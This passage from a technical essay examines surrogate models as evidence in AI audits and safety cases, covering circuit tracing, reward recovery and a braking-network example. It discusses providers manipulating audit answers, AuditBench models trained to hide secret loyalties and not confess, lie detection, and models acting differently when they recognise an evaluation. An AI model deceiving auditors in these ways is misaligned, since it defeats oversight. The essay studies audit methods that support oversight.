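The range applies only to the chosen type of surrogate, so a narrow range for logistic regressions doesn't rule out a misleading decision tree. The test also requires the model's answers for a sample of people, and an auditor who has them can calculate the gap between groups directly. The range test is therefore most useful to a regulator deciding whether to accept surrogates as evidence at all.

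### Checking answers against independent data

Direct calculation works only if the answers are genuine. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw a cleaner service than users did.

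A few altered answers can change the result of a fairness audit. If an audit uses 400 queries, 200 for each of two groups, altering two answers is enough to hide one percentage point of the gap between them.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors collect their own cases with known correct answers. The auditor sets a limit τ on how far an honest model's answers may stray from the correct ones, and treats anything beyond it as a sign of manipulation. The auditor has to keep these data private, because a company that knows both the data and the limit can always submit answers that pass the fairness and honesty tests, if such answers exist.

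With private data, the chance of detection depends on τ and on δ, the distance from the correct answers to the nearest set of answers that would pass the fairness test. Detection is certain when δ equals τ and impossible when δ is zero. The published formula for values in between can't be right, because it gives probabilities above 1 for small audits. Reversing the sign of its last term makes it consistent with the geometry. When δ is 5 percent of τ, the corrected formula gives a detection rate of about 3 percent for 100 queries and about 50 percent for 1,000.

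These rates assume that every set of answers within the limit is equally likely to come from an honest model, that such a model never exceeds the limit, and that the company alters as few answers as possible. The first assumption is optimistic. With many queries, nearly all sets of answers within the limit lie close to it, so the formula effectively assumes that the honest model is barely accurate enough. If the model is more accurate than that, the company can alter more answers unnoticed.

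Garcia Bourrée and colleagues got less encouraging results in experiments that used census data to predict employment and photographs to predict features such as a smile. In the first set of tests, companies could hide 10 to 20 points of unfairness. In the second, the auditor tolerated errors up to the error rate of the best available model and used up to 5,000 cases. The unfairness companies could hide fell to zero only for detecting smiles. On harder tasks, models that haven't been manipulated also make many mistakes, so the auditor has to tolerate errors that could equally be manipulations.

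The method is even weaker in a safety audit, because the correct answers are also the ones that pass, which makes δ zero. The braking network coasts at 80 metres and 40 m/s. If its developer reported "brake" instead, the answer would match the auditor's stopping-distance calculation, and the check would not detect the false report. The auditor needs records of what the deployed policy does, such as data from cars in use.

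### Hiding which queries belong to the audit

Godinot and colleagues try to stop the company from tailoring its answers to the audit. Their protocol uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching an entry from a database without revealing which entry it was:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate queries.
2. The company records its model's answer to every candidate and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which commits it to these answers without revealing them.
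3. The auditor secretly picks a random subset and retrieves only those answers.

The company can't tell which answers the auditor has seen, and the auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of the same size. Fetching an answer from a one-gibibyte database takes about 0.12 seconds.

In an ordinary audit, a company with a true gap d and a permitted gap t must alter at least (d − t)n answers, where n is the size of the smaller group in the audit. Under the protocol, N, the size of that group among all the candidates, takes the place of n. The company also needs a margin, because the random subset may look less fair than the full set. To pass with probability 1 − f, it is enough to alter

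(d − t + √(2 ln(4/f) / n)) × N

answers. This is a sufficient number, and Godinot and colleagues don't prove that a smaller one would fail.

To catch alterations, the auditor includes k check queries whose genuine answers are already known. If the company alters a share a of all answers, and each check query has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching at least one alteration is 1 − (1 − qa)^k. The table gives results for a company that has to hide half its gap, with 50 check queries:

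| Data and groups compared | Answers altered, ordinary audit | Answers altered, hidden queries | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, sex | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, sex | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

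Godinot and colleagues calculated these detection rates from the formula instead of observing them in trials. Detection stays below 3 percent for hate speech because the gap is small and the smaller group makes up only 8 percent of the data, so very few alterations are needed.

The share of altered answers doubles only because the company wants to be fairly sure of passing. In all seven settings tested, the required margin was larger than the permitted gap, so the calculation assumes that the company removes its entire gap instead of half. A company willing to fail the audit about half the time could alter the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the check queries would then be no more likely to catch it.

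The company also knows the full candidate set and could answer all of it with a different model. Only the check queries guard against that, and the auditor has to get the genuine answers to those queries elsewhere, for example by using the public service as an ordinary customer. No such service exists before deployment, but the auditor can keep the company's answers and repeat the queries after release. This would give clear evidence of a substitution, though only after the model is deployed.

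An auditor can fit a surrogate this way if they can list the useful states beforehand, as with the 10,000 states sampled for the braking network. DAgger doesn't suit the protocol well, because it requires querying states that the surrogate reaches only during the audit.

### How much access does an auditor need?

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are insufficient for a rigorous audit. There are too many inputs to test, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the tested outputs without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input would cause a failure instead of searching for them by trial and error. Training the model further can also reveal harmful abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed. The model's internals can provide evidence that a problem is absent. For example, if nothing inside a language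 model distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence that it doesn't flatter their politics than any number of sample conversations.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least query access. Their main argument is that the same training data, training procedure or network design can produce models that behave differently, so an auditor has to examine the trained model itself. Queries make this possible without exposing trade secrets. They also let the auditor test situations that have not yet occurred, and the same procedure works on models of any design.

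The two positions are closer than they sound. Cen and Alur agree that queries are not always enough, for instance to establish a developer's intentions, but they think full access is often unnecessary. Their weakest claim is that a system's answers in an audit are guaranteed to reflect how it behaves in practice. The Meta case is a counterexample, and Cen and Alur leave protection against manipulation to future work.

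They also point out that the burden of proof affects how much a company will disclose. A company gains nothing by providing more evidence if the auditor presumes compliance until the evidence shows otherwise, but it has a reason to open its model to inspection if the auditor presumes non-compliance.

Later evidence suggests the value of deeper access depends on the question. In the stroke-model test, access to the weights barely improved the surrogates. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave 56 language models hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58 percent with the best query-based tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that examined model internals helped on some models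 but did worse overall than the best query-based tools.

This result supports using queries, but the best tool had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which many commercial services don't allow. The experiment also used one fairly small investigator model, and a better one might get more out of the internal tools.

With access only to a model's predictions, the auditing networks of Goyal and colleagues detected altered answers no better than chance, but deeper access helped. On a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, detection rose by 0.08 with the model's raw score, by 0.06 with its last hidden layer and by another 0.05 with the layer closest to the input. Even with full access to the internals, detection was therefore far from reliable on average.

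More access also improved detection of lies by language models, but mostly for the type of lie used in training. Access to one hidden layer raised the detection score by 0.13 on average, and further layers added almost nothing. With full access and the most data, the score averaged 0.99 on the type used in training and only 0.67 on other types. For one of those other types, giving the detector more access made it worse.

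An auditor who can run the model can compute its answers and fit the surrogate to those, so they don't have to detect altered answers from a list of outputs and internal values. The auditor must control the computation as well as see the weights, because an interface on the developer's servers could still return altered results. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises, similar to on-site inspections of nuclear facilities, so that the weights never leave. Even then, the auditor has to confirm that users receive the same model. A language model may also behave differently when it recognises an evaluation, even if its developer is honest.

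## Can surrogates be built for large language models?

Most of the policies discussed so far have a few named inputs and a short list of possible actions, but language models have neither. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^5,000 forms, so an auditor can't sample the range evenly. If they fitted a tree to each prompt's length, language and topic instead, "delete the old backups" and "do not delete the old backups" would have almost the same values. The outputs are open-ended, and two replies can mean the same thing without sharing a sentence, so somebody has to judge whether the surrogate and the model agree. Behaviour can also depend on anything in a long context. An agent may refuse to send a file on page 60 of a transcript because of an instruction on page 2, and a rule based only on the latest message would miss that instruction.

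An auditor can avoid much of this by asking one type of question with few possible answers. Hartmann and colleagues did this when they audited GPT-4.1-mini's judgements about people's occupations, although their surrogate was a small language model and no easier to interpret. For broader behaviour, researchers have tried an open model, a partly rebuilt copy of the network, a reward function or a list of written rules as surrogates.

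### An open model in place of a closed one

Outsiders can rarely see the weights of the leading commercial models, but they can study the internals of an open model such as Llama or Qwen and hope that the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) tested this on eleven models: eight Llama and Qwen models with public weights, plus GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because they don't give users the probabilities that the method needs.

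Their main test used 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a larger collection of yes-or-no questions that each come with a short passage. The log-odds of model M on question x are

ℓ_M(x) = ln P(yes) − ln P(no),

which is positive when the model favours "yes". To measure how much sentence i matters, they delete it and ask again:

Δℓ_M(x, i) = ℓ_M(x) − ℓ_M(x without sentence i).

If the log-odds fall from 2 to 0.5, the sentence has an attribution of 1.5. For a surrogate S and a target T, they then define

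prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T)

attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T),

where r² is the squared correlation. A high r² requires only that one model's values follow a straight line when plotted against the other's. If the surrogate's log-odds were always 3 higher than the target's, r² would be 1, even though the surrogate would answer "yes" to many questions where the target answers "no".

The table gives median scores over all pairs of models:

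| Questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "Yes" questions that both models get right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "No" questions that both models get right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Holding the correct answer fixed removes most of the gap in the top row, where the models agree much more on the answers than on the evidence for them. Competent models give high log-odds to questions whose answer is "yes" and low ones to the rest, so the pooled data form two clusters, and the distance between the clusters raises the correlation. Attributions don't get this boost, because subtracting one log-odds value from another cancels any constant difference between the clusters. The bottom two rows need more care, because keeping only the questions that both models get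 right narrows the spread of the log-odds, which by itself lowers r². Chlenski and colleagues present these figures only as a diagnostic.

An attribution fidelity of 0.451 is well above the 0.175 for shuffled attributions and well below the 0.913 or more that repeated measurement would allow. Attribution fidelity also depends on how finely the auditor wants to explain an answer. Deleting single words instead of sentences reduced it to 0.168, while prediction fidelity stayed at 0.719.

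Open models are useful mainly because their internals are visible, but comparing those internals gave discouraging results. Attention patterns were nearly the same across the open models, with a median r² of 0.904. Yet one model's attention explained only about 0.2 percent of the variation in another's attributions. Deleting a sentence shifted the open models' internal states by similar amounts (0.843), but how far the shift pointed towards "yes" or "no" was much less similar (0.201). Matching attention in two models is therefore almost no evidence that the same sentences drive their answers.

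Surrogates can be more reliable on some prompts than their averages suggest. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, it identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82 percent of the time. Choosing the sentence by simple word overlap with the question was right 63 percent of the time, and choosing at random 29 percent. On the remaining prompts, Qwen's rate was 47 percent. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts on which it was reliable.

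This approach is somewhat circular, because measuring attribution fidelity requires the auditor to delete sentences from the closed model's prompts, which already reveals which sentences matter to it. The open model is still useful for choosing which deletions to try, or for suggesting explanations to test on the closed one. The study also covers only classification tasks, so it provides little evidence about surrogates for models that write reports or run commands.

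### A network rebuilt from readable parts

With access to the weights, an auditor can build the surrogate from the original network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. The method keeps the attention and replaces all the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network made of units called features. Each feature reads the network's state at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the original MLP outputs with as few active features as possible. Many of the resulting features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the first letter of an acronym.

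They did this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The research model's largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. The replacement model built with this transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 percent confident, so easy words did not inflate the score.

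Since 50 percent is too low to explain a particular answer, they build a local replacement model for each prompt. It keeps the attention patterns and scaling factors that the original computed on that prompt, and it adds an error term to correct whatever the transcoder got wrong. If an MLP outputs 3.0 and the transcoder gives 2.6, the error term is 0.4. The local model's output then equals the original's exactly. This match isn't evidence that the transcoder is good, because a useless one would also match if the error terms were large enough. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the error terms are specific to one input, so the match isn't guaranteed for any other prompt.

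The auditor reads the local model as an attribution graph, which traces influence from the words of the prompt through the active features to the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues apply the method to Haiku. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". They then suppressed the Texas features inside Haiku and inserted features for California, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, consider this the best kind of check available, because the answer comes from the original model. They add that the manipulated features still belong to the transcoder, so the test is only partly independent of it.

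Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically by switching off individual features in the original model and measuring the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

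Two of the method's failures matter for audits. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answered "B". The graph traced this to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step happens in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. The method also failed on a request for malware in scrambled spelling, which Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. Auditors most need to understand how a model handles unusual prompts, but a transcoder trained on ordinary text does badly on them, much as the simplified transformers did on more deeply nested brackets.

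Later criticism concerns surrogates that match a model's outputs but compute them differently. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a model that computes absolute values. When one data point made up 5 percent of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature that recognised this point and produced its answer directly, although the model itself had memorised nothing. Penalising differences in how the transcoder and the model respond to small changes in the input removed the feature, though Olah describes the result as preliminary.

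*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies a related problem. The penalty on active features can lead a transcoder to replace a multi-step calculation with a set of single-step ones. Suppose a network checks whether a and b differ and whether c and d differ, then checks whether both tests succeeded. If all four inputs are binary, four of the 16 combinations pass. A transcoder can store those four and map the inputs directly to the answer. Its output is always correct, but an auditor would wrongly conclude that the network looks up the answer instead of calculating it in steps. The study also found cases in real language models where cross-layer transcoders and simpler ones, trained on one layer at a time, led to sharply different accounts of the same behaviour.

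Newer transcoders score somewhat better on the usual measures. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a completeness score of 0.902, against 0.894 for a layer-by-layer design with the same number of active features. Completeness is the share of the input to a graph's important nodes that comes from features rather than error terms. But the score is calculated from the graph alone, so a transcoder that memorises answers could score well.

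Another recent method translates a model's internal state into a few English phrases, then trains a second network to rebuild the state from those phrases. For three Claude models, the rebuilt states captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can contain enough information to identify a state and still be wrong about what the state does.

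An auditor can use a replacement model to support a narrow claim, such as "on this prompt, suppressing these features changes the answer", if they run the test on the original model. Anyone can do this for popular open models with the tools released in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). For closed models, the auditor needs white-box access.

### A reward that fits the behaviour

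A reward function would be a compact description of a model, because it gives every possible reply a score that shows what the model favours. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out such a function from behaviour. Developers often tune a language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from a baseline model. If π₀ is the baseline, π_E the tuned model, x a prompt and y a reply, the ideal result of this tuning is

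π_E(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here β sets how strongly the tuning penalises distance from the baseline, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β ln(π_E(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

Suppose the baseline gives a polite or a rude reply with equal probability, and the tuned model gives the polite one 80 percent of the time. With β = 1, the polite reply's reward must be ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than the rude one's. Rewards of 1.39 and 0 fit, and so do 101.39 and 100. This ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reply's reward doesn't change which reply the model is more likely to give.

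A more serious ambiguity arises if the polite reply is also the shorter one in every pair the auditor has seen. A reward for politeness and a reward for brevity then explain the data equally well, but they predict opposite choices between a long polite reply and a short rude one. As with the bracket networks, the auditor has to find or write prompts on which the two explanations predict different choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards can often fit equally well even with unlimited data, and they work out how much ambiguity each type of data leaves.

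Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, recover a reward from samples of the tuned model and its baseline. For each prompt, they mix one reply from the tuned model with four from the baseline and train a network to score the tuned model's reply highest. Z(x) cancels out in this comparison, so they never have to calculate it. They tested the method on versions of Llama-2-7B, each tuned with one of five known reward models, and compared the recovered reward with the real one:

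- The rank correlation was between 0.81 and 0.89.
- The two rewards agreed on which of two replies was better in 83.8 to 87.8 percent of cases.
- They tuned the baseline again with the recovered reward. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the new model's replies beat the original tuned model's 45.8 to 49.2 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference in quality.

The recovered reward is itself a neural network, and its accuracy kept improving with size up to about 100 million parameters. To make it readable, Beigi and colleagues split its score into a sum of features. In a model that had learned to write long answers because its reward model scored them highly, they found 22 suspicious features, including ones for restating the answer and adding unnecessary caveats. Finding such features takes roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so the method can't be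 expected to reveal a kind of bad behaviour that nobody has anticipated.

An auditor also needs other evidence to show that a model pursues anything, because a recovered reward only summarises how the model's behaviour changed during tuning. The second formula can be applied to any two models that give every reply some probability, however their developers trained them. Even a model that had only copied a human writer would have a "reward" relative to its baseline.

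In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) encountered this ambiguity when they recovered rewards from two small models tuned to avoid toxic language. The best rewards separated toxic from harmless text with 84 and 89 percent accuracy. But for the smaller model, eight rewards performed about equally well while scoring text quite differently. Some penalised toxic text heavily, and others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits their needs. For an auditor trying to learn what a particular model favours, it is a reason not to read much into any single reward.

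Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) respond in *The Alignment Auditor* by estimating a range of plausible rewards and narrowing it over five rounds of data. When they tuned a model on the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by drifting off topic and breaking off mid-sentence. Tuning on rewards from later rounds produced coherent text, with about as little toxicity as tuning on the real reward. On the vaguer goal of helpfulness, however, the recovered reward scored the tuned model's reply higher in only about 73 percent of pairs.

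The narrower range can still give false confidence. To keep the calculation manageable, Bou and colleagues treat the uncertainty about each feature's weight as independent of the others. If politeness and brevity always occur together, the data determine only the sum of their weights. The calculated uncertainty about each weight would still shrink, even though how the sum divides between them would be as uncertain as before.

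### Written rules inferred from choices

Rules in plain English are the most readable surrogate. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, infer them from a set of choices between two texts. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers train a model with a written list of principles. Their method runs in the other direction:

1. A language model looks at each choice and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
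2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the data, to find out how often it leads to the recorded choice.
5. The program keeps the principles that do best, up to a fixed number.

A language model tests the list by reading it and making the choices again. Agreement is the percentage of the model's choices that match the originals. The texts and choices can come from any source, so an auditor could have the audited model make the choices. The experiments mostly used human choices.

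A list of rules is hard to test on ordinary preferences, because a language model's own choices already match most of them. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the choices in a set of 648 human comparisons, inferred rules from half, and tested them on the other half. With the rules, agreement with the reversed choices was 61 percent, compared with 34 percent for a language model that picked the text it rated better.

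The rules carry information, but 61 percent is low for a surrogate when guessing gives 50. Reversing the choices the model made without rules would have given about 66 percent, so a single instruction to pick the worse text might have beaten the whole list. The result also depends on which model reads the rules. In a smaller version of the test, GPT-4o reached 66 percent, while the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same rules. An instruction such as "prefer the less helpful answer" leaves the model to decide which answer is less helpful, so the auditor is testing the list and the model together.

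For an audit, a bigger concern is that the filter in the last step, by default, discards any principle relevant to less than 10 percent of the data. If a model chose normally except when a text mentioned one particular company, the rule describing this would probably be discarded. Findeis and colleagues call the rules a lossy compression and acknowledge that other lists could fit as well. The list is best treated as a set of suspected tendencies to check on the audited model, using pairs of texts that differ only in the relevant quality.

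### Can a surrogate be both short and faithful?

An interpretable surrogate almost certainly cannot be built for everything a broadly capable model does. A surrogate that predicts the model's answer to any factual question has to contain the facts the model has learned and the mistakes it makes. If the model's answers to ten million yes-or-no questions followed no common pattern, predicting them all would take ten million bits. At eight bits per character, that would fill a book of about 400 pages, in a code nobody could read. Allowing the surrogate to be wrong on a tenth of the questions would shorten the book by less than half.

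Even a single answer is hard to summarise. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym to different sizes:

| Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person can study 55 nodes, but the graph covers one token on one prompt and leaves out the attention. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes similar work in which the circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the full model. Removing the error terms from the larger circuits severely disrupted the model, so the readable part depended on terms that nobody had explained.

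A short surrogate can be faithful on a specific question if the model's behaviour is simple in that respect. Suppose an agent seems to ask for confirmation before every payment above $100. That rule is a surrogate, and the auditor can test it with different currencies, several small payments that add up to a large one, or an instruction many pages earlier that says confirmation is unnecessary. A language model could propose such rules and run most of the tests, as GPT-6 Astra did with the stroke models. One unconfirmed payment would refute the rule. If none turns up, the auditor has evidence only about payments in the situations tested, and still doesn't know whether the agent asks before it deletes files.

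## What can surrogate evidence support in a safety case?

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is something that must be true for the system to be safe in a given use. The evidence consists of measurements, calculations or proofs, and the argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. Developers usually divide a broad claim, such as "the car stops in time", into narrower ones about the sensors, the policy and the brakes.

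Reviewers look for doubts that would defeat the case. Suppose the developer of the braking network claims that it always brakes at distances of 15 to 60 metres and speeds of 14 m/s or more. The evidence is the four-leaf tree, which has a rule to that effect and agrees with the network on 99.75 percent of evenly spread states. A reviewer could raise doubts about each part:

- The claim may be false. One query at 25 metres and 18.5 m/s, where the network coasts, would settle that.
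- The evidence may be faulty. The developer may have measured agreement on the states used to fit the tree, or on an older version of the network.
- The argument may not hold. Even if the 99.75 percent is correct, it leaves room for a pocket of states in which the network does something else.

Safety engineers call doubts about a safety case defeaters. Surrogate evidence is especially open to doubts about the argument, because the evidence describes the surrogate while the claim is about the policy. Measuring fidelity more precisely doesn't reduce these doubts.

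*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an established method for building safety arguments to policies trained by reinforcement learning. The method has six stages, from defining what safety means for the system to deploying the model. The paper's example is a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal without running out of energy, hitting obstacles or spending too long in unsafe zones. Energy use and time in unsafe zones build up over a run, so an auditor can't judge them by reading a surrogate's rules for single states.

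### Four claims of increasing strength

| Claim | What a surrogate contributes | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The policy behaves like this on these inputs | Ideas about which inputs to try | The policy's own answers, from the version that the developer will deploy |
| No violation was found in this set | Hard cases to include in the set | A definition of a violation, and a test of the policy on every case |
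| The violation rate in use is below a stated number | Extra tests, which don't count towards the rate | Independent random trials under the conditions of use |
| No violation is possible | A simpler model to analyse, and possible counterexamples | A proof about the policy, a limit on its difference from the surrogate in every state, or a runtime check that prevents violations |

To support a claim about particular inputs, an auditor needs only the policy's outputs on those inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that an auditor can attribute evidence from queries to the system itself, while other kinds of evidence are less conclusive. A surrogate's rule is likewise less conclusive until the auditor has tested it by querying the policy.

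An auditor can use a surrogate to choose a test set that is much harder than a random one of the same size, but passing it gives little evidence about states outside the set. An auditor might test the braking network in 500 states next to the tree's thresholds and find no mistakes. The pocket isn't near any of these thresholds, so the tests would miss it.

Claims about a failure rate depend on random trials, and n trials without a failure limit the rate to about 3/n. An auditor who tests only where the surrogate predicts trouble is assuming that the surrogate is right about where the policy is safe, which is what the audit is supposed to find out. Suppose the surrogate marks 90 percent of encounters with obstacles as safe, and the auditor wants to show that the policy fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. Even if the policy never failed in the other 10 percent, the auditor would have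 to show that it fails in fewer than one in 900 of the encounters marked as safe. That takes about 2,700 trials without a failure, hardly fewer than the 2,995 needed without a surrogate.

How much evidence is enough also depends on what the reviewer presumes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which whoever wants to overturn the starting presumption has to supply the evidence. If the braking network passes 300 random trials, a reviewer who presumes that it is safe has no reason to change their mind, and neither does one who presumes that it fails at least once in 1,000 encounters. A network that fails exactly once in 1,000 encounters on average would still pass all 300 trials 74 percent of the time.

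To use a proof about the surrogate as evidence that no violation is possible, the auditor must also bound how far the policy departs from the surrogate in every relevant state.

### A fragment for the braking policy

Suppose the developer wants to use the braking network on dry roads at up to 25 m/s (90 km/h). The main claim is that the car never hits a stationary obstacle that comes into view at least 45 metres ahead. The car needs 39 metres to stop from 25 m/s.

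The auditor starts with the tree and, as before, confirms with one query that the network brakes too late at 40 m/s. The developer responds with a speed limiter, separate from the network, that caps the car at 25 m/s.

The auditor then simulates 2,995 random encounters, with speeds from 5 to 25 m/s and obstacles that appear 45 to 100 metres ahead. With no collisions, the auditor could claim a collision rate below one in 1,000. The car hits the obstacle in six encounters, about the number to expect from the pocket, and nothing in the tree pointed to these six. For example, a car doing 25 m/s brakes for an obstacle 45 metres ahead and slows to 19 m/s with 28.5 metres left. That puts it in the pocket, so it coasts until the obstacle is 20 metres away, and then it needs almost 23 metres to stop.

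The developer could retrain the network, but a simple runtime check is easier to reason about. A separate program brakes whenever the distance falls below v²/16 + 2.5 metres, where v is the speed. If the program runs 100 times a second, the car travels at most 0.25 metres before the program reacts, so it stops at least 2.25 metres short of the obstacle.

The tree helps the auditor choose the margin of 2.5 metres. According to its rules, the car normally slows to 14 m/s, coasts until the obstacle is 15 metres away and stops with 2.75 metres to spare. A check with a margin of 5 metres would take over at about 17 metres and interrupt nearly all of these stops, whereas one with a margin of 2.5 metres would not interrupt them. The auditor can confirm this by counting how often the check intervenes when the network itself is driving.

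Suppose the auditor runs 2,995 fresh encounters with the check in place, and it intervenes six times and prevents every collision. This part of the safety case could then read:

- Main claim: on dry roads, the car does not hit a stationary obstacle that comes into view at least 45 metres ahead.
- Claim A: the car never exceeds 25 m/s while the network is in control. The evidence is a set of tests of the limiter. One open doubt is whether it also works on steep downhill roads.
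- Claim B: from 25 m/s or less, the check stops the car at least 2.25 metres short. The evidence is the calculation above, together with tests of the brakes. The claim fails if the sensor overestimates the distance by more than 2.25 metres. It also fails on a wet road that halves the braking force, where the car would need 78 metres.
- Claim C: the check has to intervene in fewer than 0.4 percent of encounters. The evidence is the six interventions in 2,995 trials, which give this limit with 95 percent confidence. The open doubt is whether the simulated encounters resemble real ones.

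The tree belongs in the record of how the auditor chose the tests and how the developer chose the margin, but it isn't evidence for claims A to C. Those claims would stand even if somebody later found that the tree matched the network poorly.

Claim C matters because the check can fail too. If the check fails once in 1,000 times it is needed, and its failures are independent of the network's, both will fail in at most four encounters in a million. But their failures may well not be independent, because the network and the check use the same distance sensor. A second sensor would probably strengthen this safety case more than a better surrogate would.

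### What the rules ask for in late 2026

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to come with complete and correct instructions for use, written for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues quote its requirement that these instructions describe a system's technical capabilities "to provide information relevant to explain its output", and they present surrogates such as ORCAID's rules as a way to meet such requirements.

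Article 13 doesn't mention surrogates or set a required fidelity, though a developer could include a surrogate in the instructions. A surrogate that helps a deployer interpret an output may still not show that the policy is safe. If the surrogate has known mismatches with the policy, the instructions might not meet the requirement for correct information unless they state where the surrogate is wrong.

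Article 13 does not bind anybody yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late:

| Systems | Article 13 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

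Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though developers and users of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and could take a position on surrogates in them. Article 13 wouldn't apply directly to the braking network, because the Act leaves cars and aircraft to sector-specific rules. The July regulation moves machinery into the same category, and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

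On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

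The guidance doesn't name surrogates, but it suggests that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be a more practical way to judge whether some models' designs are sound than examining their theory. A bank could present a surrogate as either of these. Surrogates could be particularly useful for vendor models, which the guidance expects the bank to understand even if the vendor withholds the code and data. But the guidance also calls for outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened, and a surrogate fitted to those outputs can't provide that comparison.

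The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. Its note on scope doesn't define "agentic", so it is unclear whether the guidance covers a policy that places trades by itself. The guidance does cover quantitative methods based on statistical theory, so a bank that relied on a surrogate would probably have to validate the surrogate as a model too.

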